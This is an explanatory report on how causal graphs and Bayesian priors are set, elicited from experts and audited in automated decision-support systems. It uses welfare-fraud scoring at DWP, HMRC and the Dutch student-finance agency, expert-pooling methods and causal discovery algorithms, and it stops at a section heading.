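# Who sets and who audits the causal assumptions and priors in automated decision support

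## What a causal graph and a prior do in a decision-support model

A decision-support model is software that turns facts about a case into a score, a probability or a recommendation for whoever makes the decision. Welfare agencies use such models to choose which claims to check, banks to assess borrowers, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and forensic scientists to weigh evidence for a court. Often a person still makes the final decision. In November 2026, for instance, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that selects which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

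A decision-support model rests on two kinds of assumption that data alone cannot settle. The causal graph represents assumptions about what causes what. In an invented benefits office, for example, a gap between declared and recorded income could come from dishonesty or from pay that changes every week. The prior represents how likely something is assumed to be before anyone examines the case. People set both, sometimes after long deliberation and sometimes just by picking a dataset. This raises questions of authority as well as statistics, including who may set an assumption, who checks it, and who answers for it if it turns out to be wrong.

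### One claim, two priors

The office refers a claim for investigation when the probability of fraud exceeds 30%, its decision threshold. Software compares the income on each claim with tax records and flags any mismatch. A mismatch appears in 80% of fraudulent claims and in 10% of honest ones. Should the office refer a claim that has a mismatch?

Nobody can tell from those figures. Dividing 80% by 10% gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here it is 8, so a mismatch is fairly strong evidence of fraud. But the office also needs a prior, the probability of fraud before it counts the mismatch. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability after the evidence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

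posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With a prior of 2%, the prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 49, a posterior of 8 ÷ (8 + 49), or 14%, so the office does not refer the claim. With a prior of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 8 to 9, a posterior of 47%, so the office refers it. The claimant, the mismatch and the software are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes only from the prior.

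Counting claims gives the same result. Of 10,000 claims at the 2% prior, 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. A mismatch appears in 160 of the fraudulent claims and 980 of the honest ones, so fraud accounts for 160 of 1,140 mismatches. The office refers every mismatched claim if the prior is above about 5.1%, and none if it is below.

An office that takes its prior from a published fraud rate needs to know the rate's denominator. In a written answer printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions put benefit fraud at 2.2% without giving one. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, estimated fraud and error in that benefit at 2.0% for 2024–25. That is a share of money paid out, not of claimants, as the National Audit Office explains in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).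 HMRC also found fraud or error in about 50% of its other Child Benefit compliance enquiries. Both figures can be right, because the 50% covers only cases that staff had already picked out as suspicious.

Taking a prior from such cases can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 2% of all claims are fraudulent, but the invented office sets its prior at 14%, the share of its past investigations of mismatched claims that found fraud. That prior already reflects the mismatch, so when the office applies the likelihood ratio of 8 again, the posterior rises to 57%. The office then refers every claimant with a mismatch, although the evidence supports a probability of fraud of only 14%.

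The 30% threshold, by contrast, reflects a trade-off between errors. An office that refers claims with a fraud probability of 30% or more acts as if the benefit of catching a fraudulent claim were 7/3 of the harm of investigating an honest one, since at 30% the expected gain equals the expected harm (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3).

### Adding an arrow

A causal graph is a diagram without loops in which each arrow stands for one variable's direct influence on another. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) gives the usual terms, calling the variable an arrow leaves a parent and the one it reaches a child. A causal pathway is a chain of arrows through which one variable influences another. So far the benefits office's graph has a single arrow, from fraud to mismatch.

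A caseworker then points out that honest claimants with irregular work can show a mismatch because their wages reach the tax records in a different month from the one they declared. The office adds an arrow from irregular work to mismatch. It also assumes that fraud is equally common among irregular and regular workers, so it draws no arrow between irregular work and fraud. One claimant in nine works irregularly. Among honest claims, 50% of those from irregular workers and 5% of those from regular workers show a mismatch, which still averages 10%. Fraudulent claims show a mismatch 80% of the time, whatever the work pattern.

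The likelihood ratio is now 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6, for irregular workers and 80 ÷ 5, or 16, for everyone else.

| Prior | Posterior, work pattern ignored | Posterior, irregular work | Posterior, regular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 3% | 25% |
| 10% | 47% | 15% | 64% |

At the 10% prior, irregular workers drop below the threshold while the others rise further above it. Irregular work offers another explanation for the mismatch, so the mismatch is weaker evidence of fraud for these workers, even though they are no more honest than anyone else in this example. Among 9,000 claims, the office would have referred 1,530 under the old graph, including 810 honest ones. Under the new graph, it refers 1,000, including 360 honest ones. The extra arrow spares 450 honest claimants but also lets 80 fraudulent ones through. At the 2% prior, it changes no referrals.

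HMRC ran into this problem in 2025, when it used Home Office travel data to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. It treated a long apparent absence as a reason to open an enquiry and suspend payment, but claimants could appear to be absent for other reasons. The data recorded intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure, and people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from Ireland looked as if they had never returned. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC moved that check to the end of the process for the first full rollout.

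The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were confirmed cases of ineligibility, compared with 54% in the pilot. Other changes make the comparison rough, and HMRC attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The harm to eligible claimants is clearer. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that more than 8,000 of them had their payments suspended without warning. HMRC was matching records, not calculating posteriors, but its reasoning was similar to the invented office's. Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar reasoning when it raised welfare debts by assuming that people earned their annual income evenly through the year.

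### Models without a drawn graph

Many developers never draw a graph. They make causal assumptions anyway, when they choose a model's variables, its target and its training data.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a simulated model that ranks American food-benefit cases by their risk of payment error. It predicts that risk from household size, income, deductions, shelter expenses, the size of the benefit relative to the maximum, and the time since the household's last approval. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, combines many small branching rules and uses whatever patterns improve the prediction. Work pattern is not an input, so if irregular pay causes errors, the model can reflect that only indirectly, through the other inputs. The researchers also pooled cases from different states and applied the same prediction function to all of them. In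 graph terms, they chose to leave out any arrow from the state to the error that bypasses the listed inputs, which may be a sensible simplification.

Simpler software also has assumptions built in. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO scored students on the risk that they were wrongly claiming the higher grant for students living away from their parents. The score used type of education, age and distance from the parental home. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that DUO drew on its investigators' "experience" to develop the risk profile. A belief such as that students who live close to their parents are more likely to cheat became points in the score, without a diagram where anyone could see and challenge it.

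The choice of target adds another assumption, that the label in the data is a good proxy for the outcome decision-makers care about, which nobody observes directly. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the link between the label and this outcome a "measurement model". They argue that all predictive decision-support models contain such a link, often unstated, and that developers cannot learn it from past data because the true outcome is missing there. High accuracy in predicting the label therefore doesn't show that the label is a good proxy.

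DWP, for example, uses a model to assess requests for Universal Credit advances, which is money that new claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. According to the transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent, and its target comes from the outcomes of earlier requests. In the fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused payment. Refusal and fraud overlap but are not the same. If staff tend to refuse honest people who struggle to produce documents, a model trained on refusals will assign similar people a higher probability of fraud.

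Training data add the problem of selective labels. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of re-arrest, which courts can observe only among defendants they have released. For fraud, the office mostly learns the truth about claims it chose to investigate. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026), on American medical claims, describes confirmed fraud labels as "rare, delayed, and shaped by enforcement capacity". As a partial remedy, DWP mixes a random control group in with the high-risk referrals and does not tell staff which is which. Staff decisions on a random sample give a far better estimate of the base rate than decisions on suspicious cases do, though the result is still a rate of refusal.

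### Why more data may not settle the graph

It would be convenient if a large enough dataset could pick the right graph. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, explains with three variables why it often cannot. Put into the terms of the benefits office, they might be irregular work, fluctuating income and income mismatches. Three stories are plausible:

- Irregular work makes income fluctuate, and fluctuating income produces mismatches.
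- Fluctuating income produces mismatches and also pushes people into irregular work.
- A mismatch leads to a suspended payment, which makes income fluctuate, which pushes people into irregular work.

All three graphs imply the same statistical pattern: once income is known, work pattern and mismatch carry no further information about each other. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. If the effects are linear and the random variation in each variable follows a bell curve, the three graphs fit exactly the same data. But they predict different results if the office helped claimants into regular jobs. Under the first graph, mismatches would fall by an amount that Ni calculates by multiplying the strengths of the two arrows. Under the other two, mismatches would not change. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which graph is right. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient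 for Causal Inference* (2025) states that no statistical test can single out one member of such a class, even with infinite data.

*Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes two ways to determine the direction of the arrows when equivalent graphs fit the data equally well. An office can intervene, for example by changing the reporting rules for some claimants and watching the mismatches, or a statistician can add assumptions about the form of the relationships. Ni shows that the direction of both arrows becomes identifiable if the random variation is independent and does not follow a bell curve. The directions are also identifiable if every variable has the same amount of random variation, but that assumption can fail if someone records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, so it is a weak basis for a referral policy. Not every pair of graphs is equivalent, so a reviewer can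 test graphs against the data and rule some of them out.

To score today's claims, the benefits office largely does not need to know which way the arrows point. The 15% and 64% posteriors follow from the frequencies, and any graph that fits those frequencies gives the same numbers. Direction matters when someone changes one of the variables. Zapata Gonzalez simulated a factory in which batch size influenced both staffing and energy use, while staffing had no effect on energy use. Models trained on all the variables gave staffing a large role in predicting energy use, and they predicted well as long as nothing changed. When the simulation fixed the batch size at 300 units, the weighted error of one such model rose from under 1% to 42%. The error of the same method trained along the causal graph stayed under 1%. The comparison favours the causal approach, because Zapata Gonzalez supplied the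 correct graph and did not try wrong ones. Outside a simulation, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can fully verify a graph.

### Five roles

If nobody can fully verify a graph, it matters who chose it and who has examined it since. Five roles are worth distinguishing. The specifier fixes the graph or the prior. The builder turns those assumptions into working software. The reviewer, who must be someone other than the specifier, tests the assumptions or how the office uses them. An auditor is a reviewer who reports to someone outside the modelling team. The decider acts on the individual case. The fifth role is answering for the result, which includes explaining it and correcting it if it is wrong.

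Most of these roles have an identifiable holder for the advances model. A DWP employee decides each referred request, and the department reviews the model through its own fairness assessment. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified information about the model on a visit, according to its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The senior responsible owner is the head of the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the team DWP lists for the tool. The specifier is harder to identify because the published record doesn't name anyone who chose the inputs or the target, and DWP withholds the model's architecture and development data under freedom of information law.

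HMRC's travel-data exercise shows how easily a specifier can go unnoticed. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check because the temporary workers assigned to the rollout lacked the experience to do it. They saw this as a staffing matter, but in causal terms they had removed a safeguard against innocent explanations for the evidence. HMRC had not appointed a senior responsible owner, who would have had to approve the change.

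### Facts and norms

Whether an arrow belongs in the graph is a factual question, and so is the true value of a prior, though it may be hard to find out. Whether an office may let a particular pathway influence its decisions is a normative question, which data cannot answer.

Suppose that women in the invented example do more irregular work than men. At the 10% prior, an office that ignores work pattern refers half of honest irregular workers and one in twenty honest regular workers. Honest women would then face more referrals than honest men, even though the model does not include sex. This follows from the numbers. The remaining question is whether the route from sex through irregular work and mismatch to referral is an admissible pathway, meaning one through which a protected trait may lawfully or acceptably influence a decision.

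The Dutch student grants case raised both questions in practice. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) found that the three traits in DUO's score tracked migration background. The researchers grouped students by these traits. In the group with the most high-risk labels, the software had labelled 50% of students high risk, and an estimated 41% of students had a non-European migration background. In the group with the fewest, the figures were 3% and 10%. Under EU law, such a disparity can be lawful if the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and the researchers state that their statistical tool alone cannot establish prohibited discrimination. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

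Removing a trait from a model's inputs does not necessarily remove disparities linked to that trait. IMA was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in DWP's advances model, but DWP's own analysis found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused referred claims from both groups at equivalent rates. The model can produce this disparity without using nationality because other characteristics of a claim can vary with it. DWP treated the mismatch between referral and refusal rates as a reason to retrain the model, but judged it reasonable to keep the model running in the meantime. That decision is a judgement about how much disparity is tolerable and for how long, not a measurement, and expertise in fraud detection gives nobody special authority to make it.

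## How experts' knowledge becomes a graph and a set of priors

The invented benefits office added its arrow from irregular work to mismatch because a caseworker happened to point out the problem. Elicitation is a more deliberate, structured procedure for turning what experts know into a graph or into probabilities. Developers tend to use it when they have too little data. One common use is in building a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of 69 such networks for environmental risk, of which 18 took their probabilities from experts alone and another 41 combined experts with data.

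Most of the evidence on how well elicitation works comes from engineering, environmental and medical studies. Little of it concerns automated decision support, so applying it to decisions about benefits or credit takes some extrapolation.

### Choosing the experts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) sets out a detailed, general procedure in ten steps. The commission wrote it for its own staff, not for builders of decision-support models. Staff define the question, form a panel, plan the project, give the experts a common dataset, refine the questions and train the panel. They then elicit judgements, combine them and document the result, with peer reviewers taking part. The procedure draws heavily on rules for earthquake-risk panels. It aims to represent the "center, body, and range of the technical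 community's views", so a panel whose members all think alike would defeat the purpose.

The benefits office's choice of panel could largely determine the prior. Fraud investigators mostly see claims that somebody already suspected, while welfare advisers often meet honest people whose payments have stopped. Each group is likely to generalise from the cases it sees.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Facilitators using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a group agrees on a probability distribution, ask experts about vested interests before they give any numbers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes working with three consultants to set priors for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three had helped to develop or study the test, and two had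 helped write the grant application. Replacing them would have been hard, because the only data on the test's performance came from work they had taken part in. Declaring an interest alerts the facilitator to possible bias but doesn't correct the prior.

### Drawing the arrows

The experts first have to agree on what the variables mean. If one of them takes "irregular work" to mean only zero-hours contracts and another includes the self-employed, they may disagree about an arrow in the graph even though they agree about the facts.

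*Reflection on modern methods*, a guide for health services researchers, divides the drawing of a causal graph into four phases. Experts brainstorm a first graph that covers several outcomes, then refine it around one outcome. Next, they comment on graphs that the research team has drawn from the literature. Finally, the team reconciles all the proposals into a set of graphs, preserving disagreements that a single graph would hide.

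Experts can also draw the graph independently by answering, for each pair of variables, whether one influences the other and in which direction. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) sets out this approach for large groups. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of 234 health articles, found that published graphs averaged 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so each expert would answer 66 questions before giving any probabilities.

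Counting votes on each arrow is an obvious way to reconcile the answers, but it can fail. Suppose three caseworkers each draw two arrows:

- One thinks irregular work makes income fluctuate, and fluctuating income produces mismatches.
- Another thinks fluctuating income produces mismatches, and a mismatch, by stopping payments, pushes people into irregular work.
- The last thinks mismatches push people into irregular work, and irregular work makes income fluctuate.

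Every arrow has two votes out of three, so a majority vote keeps them all. Together they form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain and which none of the caseworkers drew. The office could fix this by adding dates to the variables, so that this month's mismatch influences next month's work.

Other differences are only in detail. If one expert draws an arrow from irregular work straight to mismatch and another puts fluctuating income between them, the office can keep the longer version. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives formal conditions for merging graphs this way, on the simplifying assumption that each expert is certain of their own graph. Experts may also draw different graphs that are Markov equivalent. *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (2011) criticises an earlier method of combining experts' graphs for ignoring this possibility.

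There is little evidence on how closely independently drawn graphs agree. The closest measurement comes from a study covered in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a survey of ways to elicit causal beliefs. When one coder in that study assigned a causal link between two factors, the other did too 77% of the time. At that rate, two coders would share about 22 of the 29 arrows in an average health graph. They would agree on both arrows of a two-arrow pathway about 59% of the time, if agreement on each arrow is independent. These coders were interpreting other people's beliefs. Experts drawing their own graphs can also disagree about the world, so they may well agree less.

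Many researchers skip these steps or don't report them. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 causal graphs. The researchers who drew the graphs reported involving experts in 11 and gave no justification for the arrows in 50.

### Why the numbers multiply

Once the graph is settled, each variable needs probabilities. A variable with no arrows into it needs only a prior. Any other variable needs a probability for every combination of its causes, so a yes/no variable with n yes/no causes needs 2ⁿ of them. Five causes require 32 probabilities and ten require 1,024. More generally, Drury and colleagues calculate how many probabilities a variable needs by multiplying the number of states of each cause, then multiplying the result by one less than the number of states of the effect.

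Nobody can give 1,024 careful answers, so developers ask for fewer numbers and fill in the rest by assumption. The noisy-OR method asks for one number per cause, the probability that the cause, when present, fails to produce the effect. It assumes that causes work independently and that the effect never occurs without one of them:

probability of effect = 1 − (product of the failure probabilities of the causes present)

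In the benefits office, fraud fails to produce a mismatch 20% of the time, and irregular work fails to produce one 50% of the time. Noisy-OR gives a fraudulent irregular worker a 90% chance of a mismatch (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), although the office had assumed 80%. It also gives honest regular workers a zero chance, when in fact 5% of them show a mismatch. Adding a background cause that is always present corrects the figure for honest regular workers but barely changes the 90%.

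The ranked-nodes method suits variables with ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. It places the levels on a scale from 0 to 1, and experts give each cause a weight. The method usually centres the effect's distribution on the weighted average of the causes, with a spread that the experts also choose. If five causes and their effect each have five levels, the full probability table needs 12,500 numbers, while the ranked-nodes method needs five weights and a spread. However, the method assumes that the effect moves steadily with each cause. A weighted average can't represent a cause that is harmful only at medium levels, or only alongside another cause.

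Drury and colleagues tested how much accuracy other shortcuts lose. They took one variable, anxiety, from a published model of cardiovascular risk based on 205,087 health records. In that model, anxiety has four causes (sex, depression, high blood pressure and sleep duration), and its full table has 24 probabilities. The table below shows the average error per probability, which is the total error divided by 24.

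| Shortcut | Main assumption | Numbers needed | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | Causes matter only by turning a single switch on or off | 2 | 5.3 |
| Merging two causes | A simple rule, such as "both present", captures their joint effect | 8 | 2.1 |
| Separate mechanisms | Each cause acts independently | 9 | 2.3 |
| Dropping a cause | The dropped cause has no influence | 12 | 2.7 |
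| Grouped mechanisms | Causes interact within groups but not between them | 14 | 1.5 |

These are best cases, because a computer chose each approximation using the full table. For the single switch, it searched among more than eight million possible rules. A panel would have to find a good rule by discussion, and without the full table it could not tell how much accuracy the rule had lost.

### Asking for probabilities

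Elicitors usually ask for a range as well as a best guess. An expert might put the fraud rate at 3%, with one chance in twenty that it is below 1% and one in twenty that it is above 8%. Four protocols are widely used to get such answers from a panel.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the panel reaches one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous rounds with controlled feedback | Convergence, or a formula if experts still differ |
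| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Private estimates, a discussion, then private revisions | A formula applied to the revised estimates |
| SHELF | Private estimates, then a discussion led by a facilitator | A distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | None required | An average weighted by performance on test questions |

In Delphi, anonymity protects junior experts from senior ones, but it can also leave the experts little chance to question each other's reasons. IDEA adds a discussion and still lets people change their minds in private, but its final answer comes from a formula and may be one that no expert holds. When Williams and colleagues gave their three consultants equal weight, some of the pooled distributions had two peaks. One treated success rates near 80% and near 100% as likely but a rate near 90% as unlikely. That distribution accurately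 records the consultants' disagreement, but it makes little medical sense as one person's belief.

SHELF avoids such results by having the group agree. A confident speaker could sway the others, or experts could refuse to give way, so the experts judge what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert can accept that judgement without giving up a personal view. SHELF produced the narrowest distributions in the motor neurone study, but Williams and colleagues could not tell whether the consultants had learned from each other or become overconfident together.

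Formal elicitation takes time. Drury and colleagues cite UK government advice to start with less formal estimates and reserve formal elicitation for the variables that warrant it.

### Pooling three experts

In Roger Cooke's classical model, an analyst tests experts before weighting their judgments. Along with the real question, each expert answers seed questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each seed question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark out four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

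Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. With N seed questions, expected shares pₖ and observed shares sₖ, the mismatch between the two is:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The accuracy score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. In other words, it is roughly the chance that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do this badly through bad luck. A second score rewards narrow answers. For each question it adds up pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the question's plausible range that bin k covers, and it then averages over the questions. The two scores give the weight:

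weight ∝ accuracy × information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off

Suppose three experts each estimate the fraud rate for the benefits office and answer ten seed questions. The information scores are invented, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Truths in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Mean estimate of fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 2% |
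| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 4% |
| C | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0 | 12% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside C's 90% range on six questions out of ten. Equal weighting gives a prior of 6%, and performance weighting gives 2.9%. A mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises these to posteriors of 34% and 19%. The office's referral threshold is 30%, so it would refer every claimant with a mismatch under equal weighting and none under performance weighting.

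Before using either prior, the office should show the experts what it implies. Williams and colleagues turned each consultant's answers into a picture of 100 patients, coloured by test result, and invited corrections. The benefits office could tell its panel that a 6% prior implies mismatches in 1,420 of every 10,000 claims, against about 1,200 for a 2.9% prior. It can then compare these figures with the actual count, although the comparison depends on the assumed mismatch rates of 80% and 10% being right. Telling experts how many people the office would refer is riskier, since someone who dislikes the policy might skew the prior to change it.

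Ignoring C could be unfair, because C may know about a new type of fraud that the others have missed, and seed questions about familiar facts would not reveal that. In the motor neurone study, a similar exclusion depended on four seed questions, which asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Cooke's method gave the three consultants weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. The first consultant's answers had differed sharply on those four questions. Without them, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so the excluded consultant would have had the most influence. The consultants' views moved closer together when the group discussed the questions.

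### How well experts and pools perform

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% had an accuracy score below 0.05. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

These figures may make the experts look somewhat worse than they are, because the accuracy score treats seed questions as independent. One panel, for example, had to estimate the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions, and an unexpected worldwide surge would have made well-calibrated experts wrong on all eight. If the seed questions in the 45 studies carried only half the information they appear to, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 would fall to 53%, which is still a poor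 result for people answering questions in their own field.

Differences in experts' performance do seem to persist across questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. If good scores were luck, experts' scores would vary as much in the shuffled panels as in the real ones. Scores in the real panels varied far more than chance could explain.

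Researchers disagree more about whether performance weighting beats equal weighting on new questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, recount the early tests. Robert Clemen found performance weighting ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40. These tests removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Cooke objects that removing a question an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting that question.

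Colson and Cooke instead set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues found that it did better in 42 of 49 studies, which involved 530 experts.

That is a strong record, though it was measured with Cooke's own score, which multiplies accuracy by information. On accuracy alone, equal weighting did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting scored higher on the combined measure because its distributions were narrower. An office that worries mainly about false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

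Performance weighting has a more modest advantage over equal weighting when judged by the size of forecasting errors. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' best guesses as a benchmark. Its errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted ones. The ratio of these figures suggests that equal weighting's errors were only about 13% larger than performance weighting's. Most of the improvement over the benchmark came from pooling whole distributions instead of best guesses.

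One of their examples shows why. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' best guesses averaged 533, but the midpoints of both pooled distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026) later found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors include misses so extreme that the average of their guesses may not stabilize as more guesses are added.

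Cooke's method normally chooses the cut-off that gives the pool its best score on the seed questions, which often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight. Calleo's simulations suggest that this concentrates the weight too much. Compared with equal weights, performance weights without a cut-off reduced a standard measure of error on new questions by 13% to 19%, while weights with the optimised cut-off reduced it little or not at all. Performance weights without a cut-off therefore look like a sensible default if the office has enough good seed questions. Ten may be too few, since Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements.

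There is less evidence on group discussion. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with both kinds of weighting on their ten seed questions. SHELF scored best on two of three measures and Cooke's method on the third. With three experts, this result is only suggestive. The SHELF group also had an advantage because it was answering the same questions a second time and could see everyone's first answers.

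### The casualty-triage network

A robot system for mass-casualty incidents shows how informal elicitation can be. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues built it for a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and describe it in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025). Drones and ground robots observe casualties from a distance, and separate AI modules label signs such as bleeding or closed eyes. A Bayesian network then combines the labels and estimates what the modules missed.

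The engineers had no suitable training data, so they individually interviewed three experts, each with more than ten years' field experience in emergency medicine, and drafted the graph and probability tables from the interviews. They converted the experts' descriptions into probabilities, assigning 0.8 to 0.95 to strong causal relationships, such as a leg amputation that "almost always causes severe hemorrhage", 0.4 to 0.6 to moderate associations, and values close to the baseline to weak ones. The experts then checked the draft for gaps and challenged its assumptions, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.

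In two field trials with 20 casualties, the system had to report nine findings for each person, or 180 in all. The robots alone got 25 right, and with the network they got 96 right. Much of the gain came from answering more often, as attempts rose from 55 to 171, while the share that were correct rose from 46% to 56%. A later paper, *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), reports that the network also beat random guessing on every finding. Telling how much of the improvement came from the graph and how much from the priors would require a tougher comparison, with a system that fills each gap with the most common answer.

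The engineers specified most of the network's assumptions, although its authority comes from the medical experts. The engineers decided which statements became arrows and what number "almost always" stood for. They gave a casualty with a head wound a 0.7 probability of closed eyes, a value that falls between their own bands for strong and moderate links. DARPA also influenced the specification, because its scoring sheet determined which nine findings mattered.

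One important assumption was about engineering rather than medicine. According to the 2025 paper, the network treats each label from an AI module as certain. Yet fewer than half of the labels were correct when the robots worked alone. The 2026 paper describes the labels as uncertain evidence in one place and as direct evidence in another. The engineers had to judge how far to trust a camera, and emergency-medicine experts would have had little basis for correcting them.

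The experts checked a draft based partly on their own advice, so their review was not independent. They also started from the engineers' numbers, and people tend to stay close to the first number they see. The team could have asked each expert for key probabilities before showing them the draft, then kept their answers from before and after. Neither paper reports the experts' individual probabilities or the entries they changed, so readers cannot tell which numbers the experts actively supported and which they left alone.

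## Graphs and priors drafted by algorithms and language models

Software can draft a causal graph or a set of priors much faster than a panel of experts, who must be assembled and each asked about every pair of variables. Causal discovery algorithms infer arrows from data, while language models generate arrows and probabilities based on their training text.

### How an algorithm finds an arrow

Suppose the benefits office fully investigates a random sample of 9,000 claims, so it knows which are fraudulent whether or not they show a mismatch. A causal discovery algorithm receives three columns (fraud, irregular work and mismatch) and no information about what they mean.

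The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if tests show that the two variables are independent, either overall or after accounting for others. Fraud is equally common among irregular and regular workers, so PC removes the link between fraud and irregular work. The other two links stay, and PC then tries to determine their direction. Among claims with a mismatch, fraud is much rarer for irregular workers than for regular ones (15% against 64% at the 10% prior). When two variables are unrelated overall but become related once a third is known, PC points both arrows at the third, which here is mismatch. The chains in Ni's example do not contain this pattern, so data could not settle their direction.

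FCI (Fast Causal Inference) runs similar tests but allows for hidden common causes. A family crisis, for example, might lead someone both to hide income and to make honest reporting mistakes. FCI's output would therefore rule out mismatches as a cause of fraud, but would not show whether fraud causes mismatches or the two share a hidden cause.

GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) gives each graph a score, then adds and removes arrows for as long as the score improves. A common score is:

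score = log-likelihood − (k ÷ 2) × ln n

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of probabilities the graph needs, and n is the number of records. An arrow from irregular work to fraud would need one more probability. With 9,000 records, the arrow would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 4.6 to be included, which is very unlikely if irregular work and fraud are really independent.

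*CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2024) lists four assumptions behind causal discovery. The true graph has no loops, each variable is independent of everything but its own effects once its direct causes are known, no effects cancel out exactly, and no pair of variables has a hidden common cause. FCI drops the last assumption. The researchers add that real data rarely meet all four, often because of biased sampling. The benefits office could easily end up with a biased sample. If it investigated only claims with a mismatch, fraud would look four times as common among regular workers, and PC or GES would link work pattern to fraud although no such link exists among claimants as a whole.

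No algorithm for drafting causal graphs is reliably the best. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared many of them on 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs and on some real datasets. The rankings varied with the kind of system, and success on standard synthetic data did not reliably carry over to real data.

### Three graphs of the same incomes

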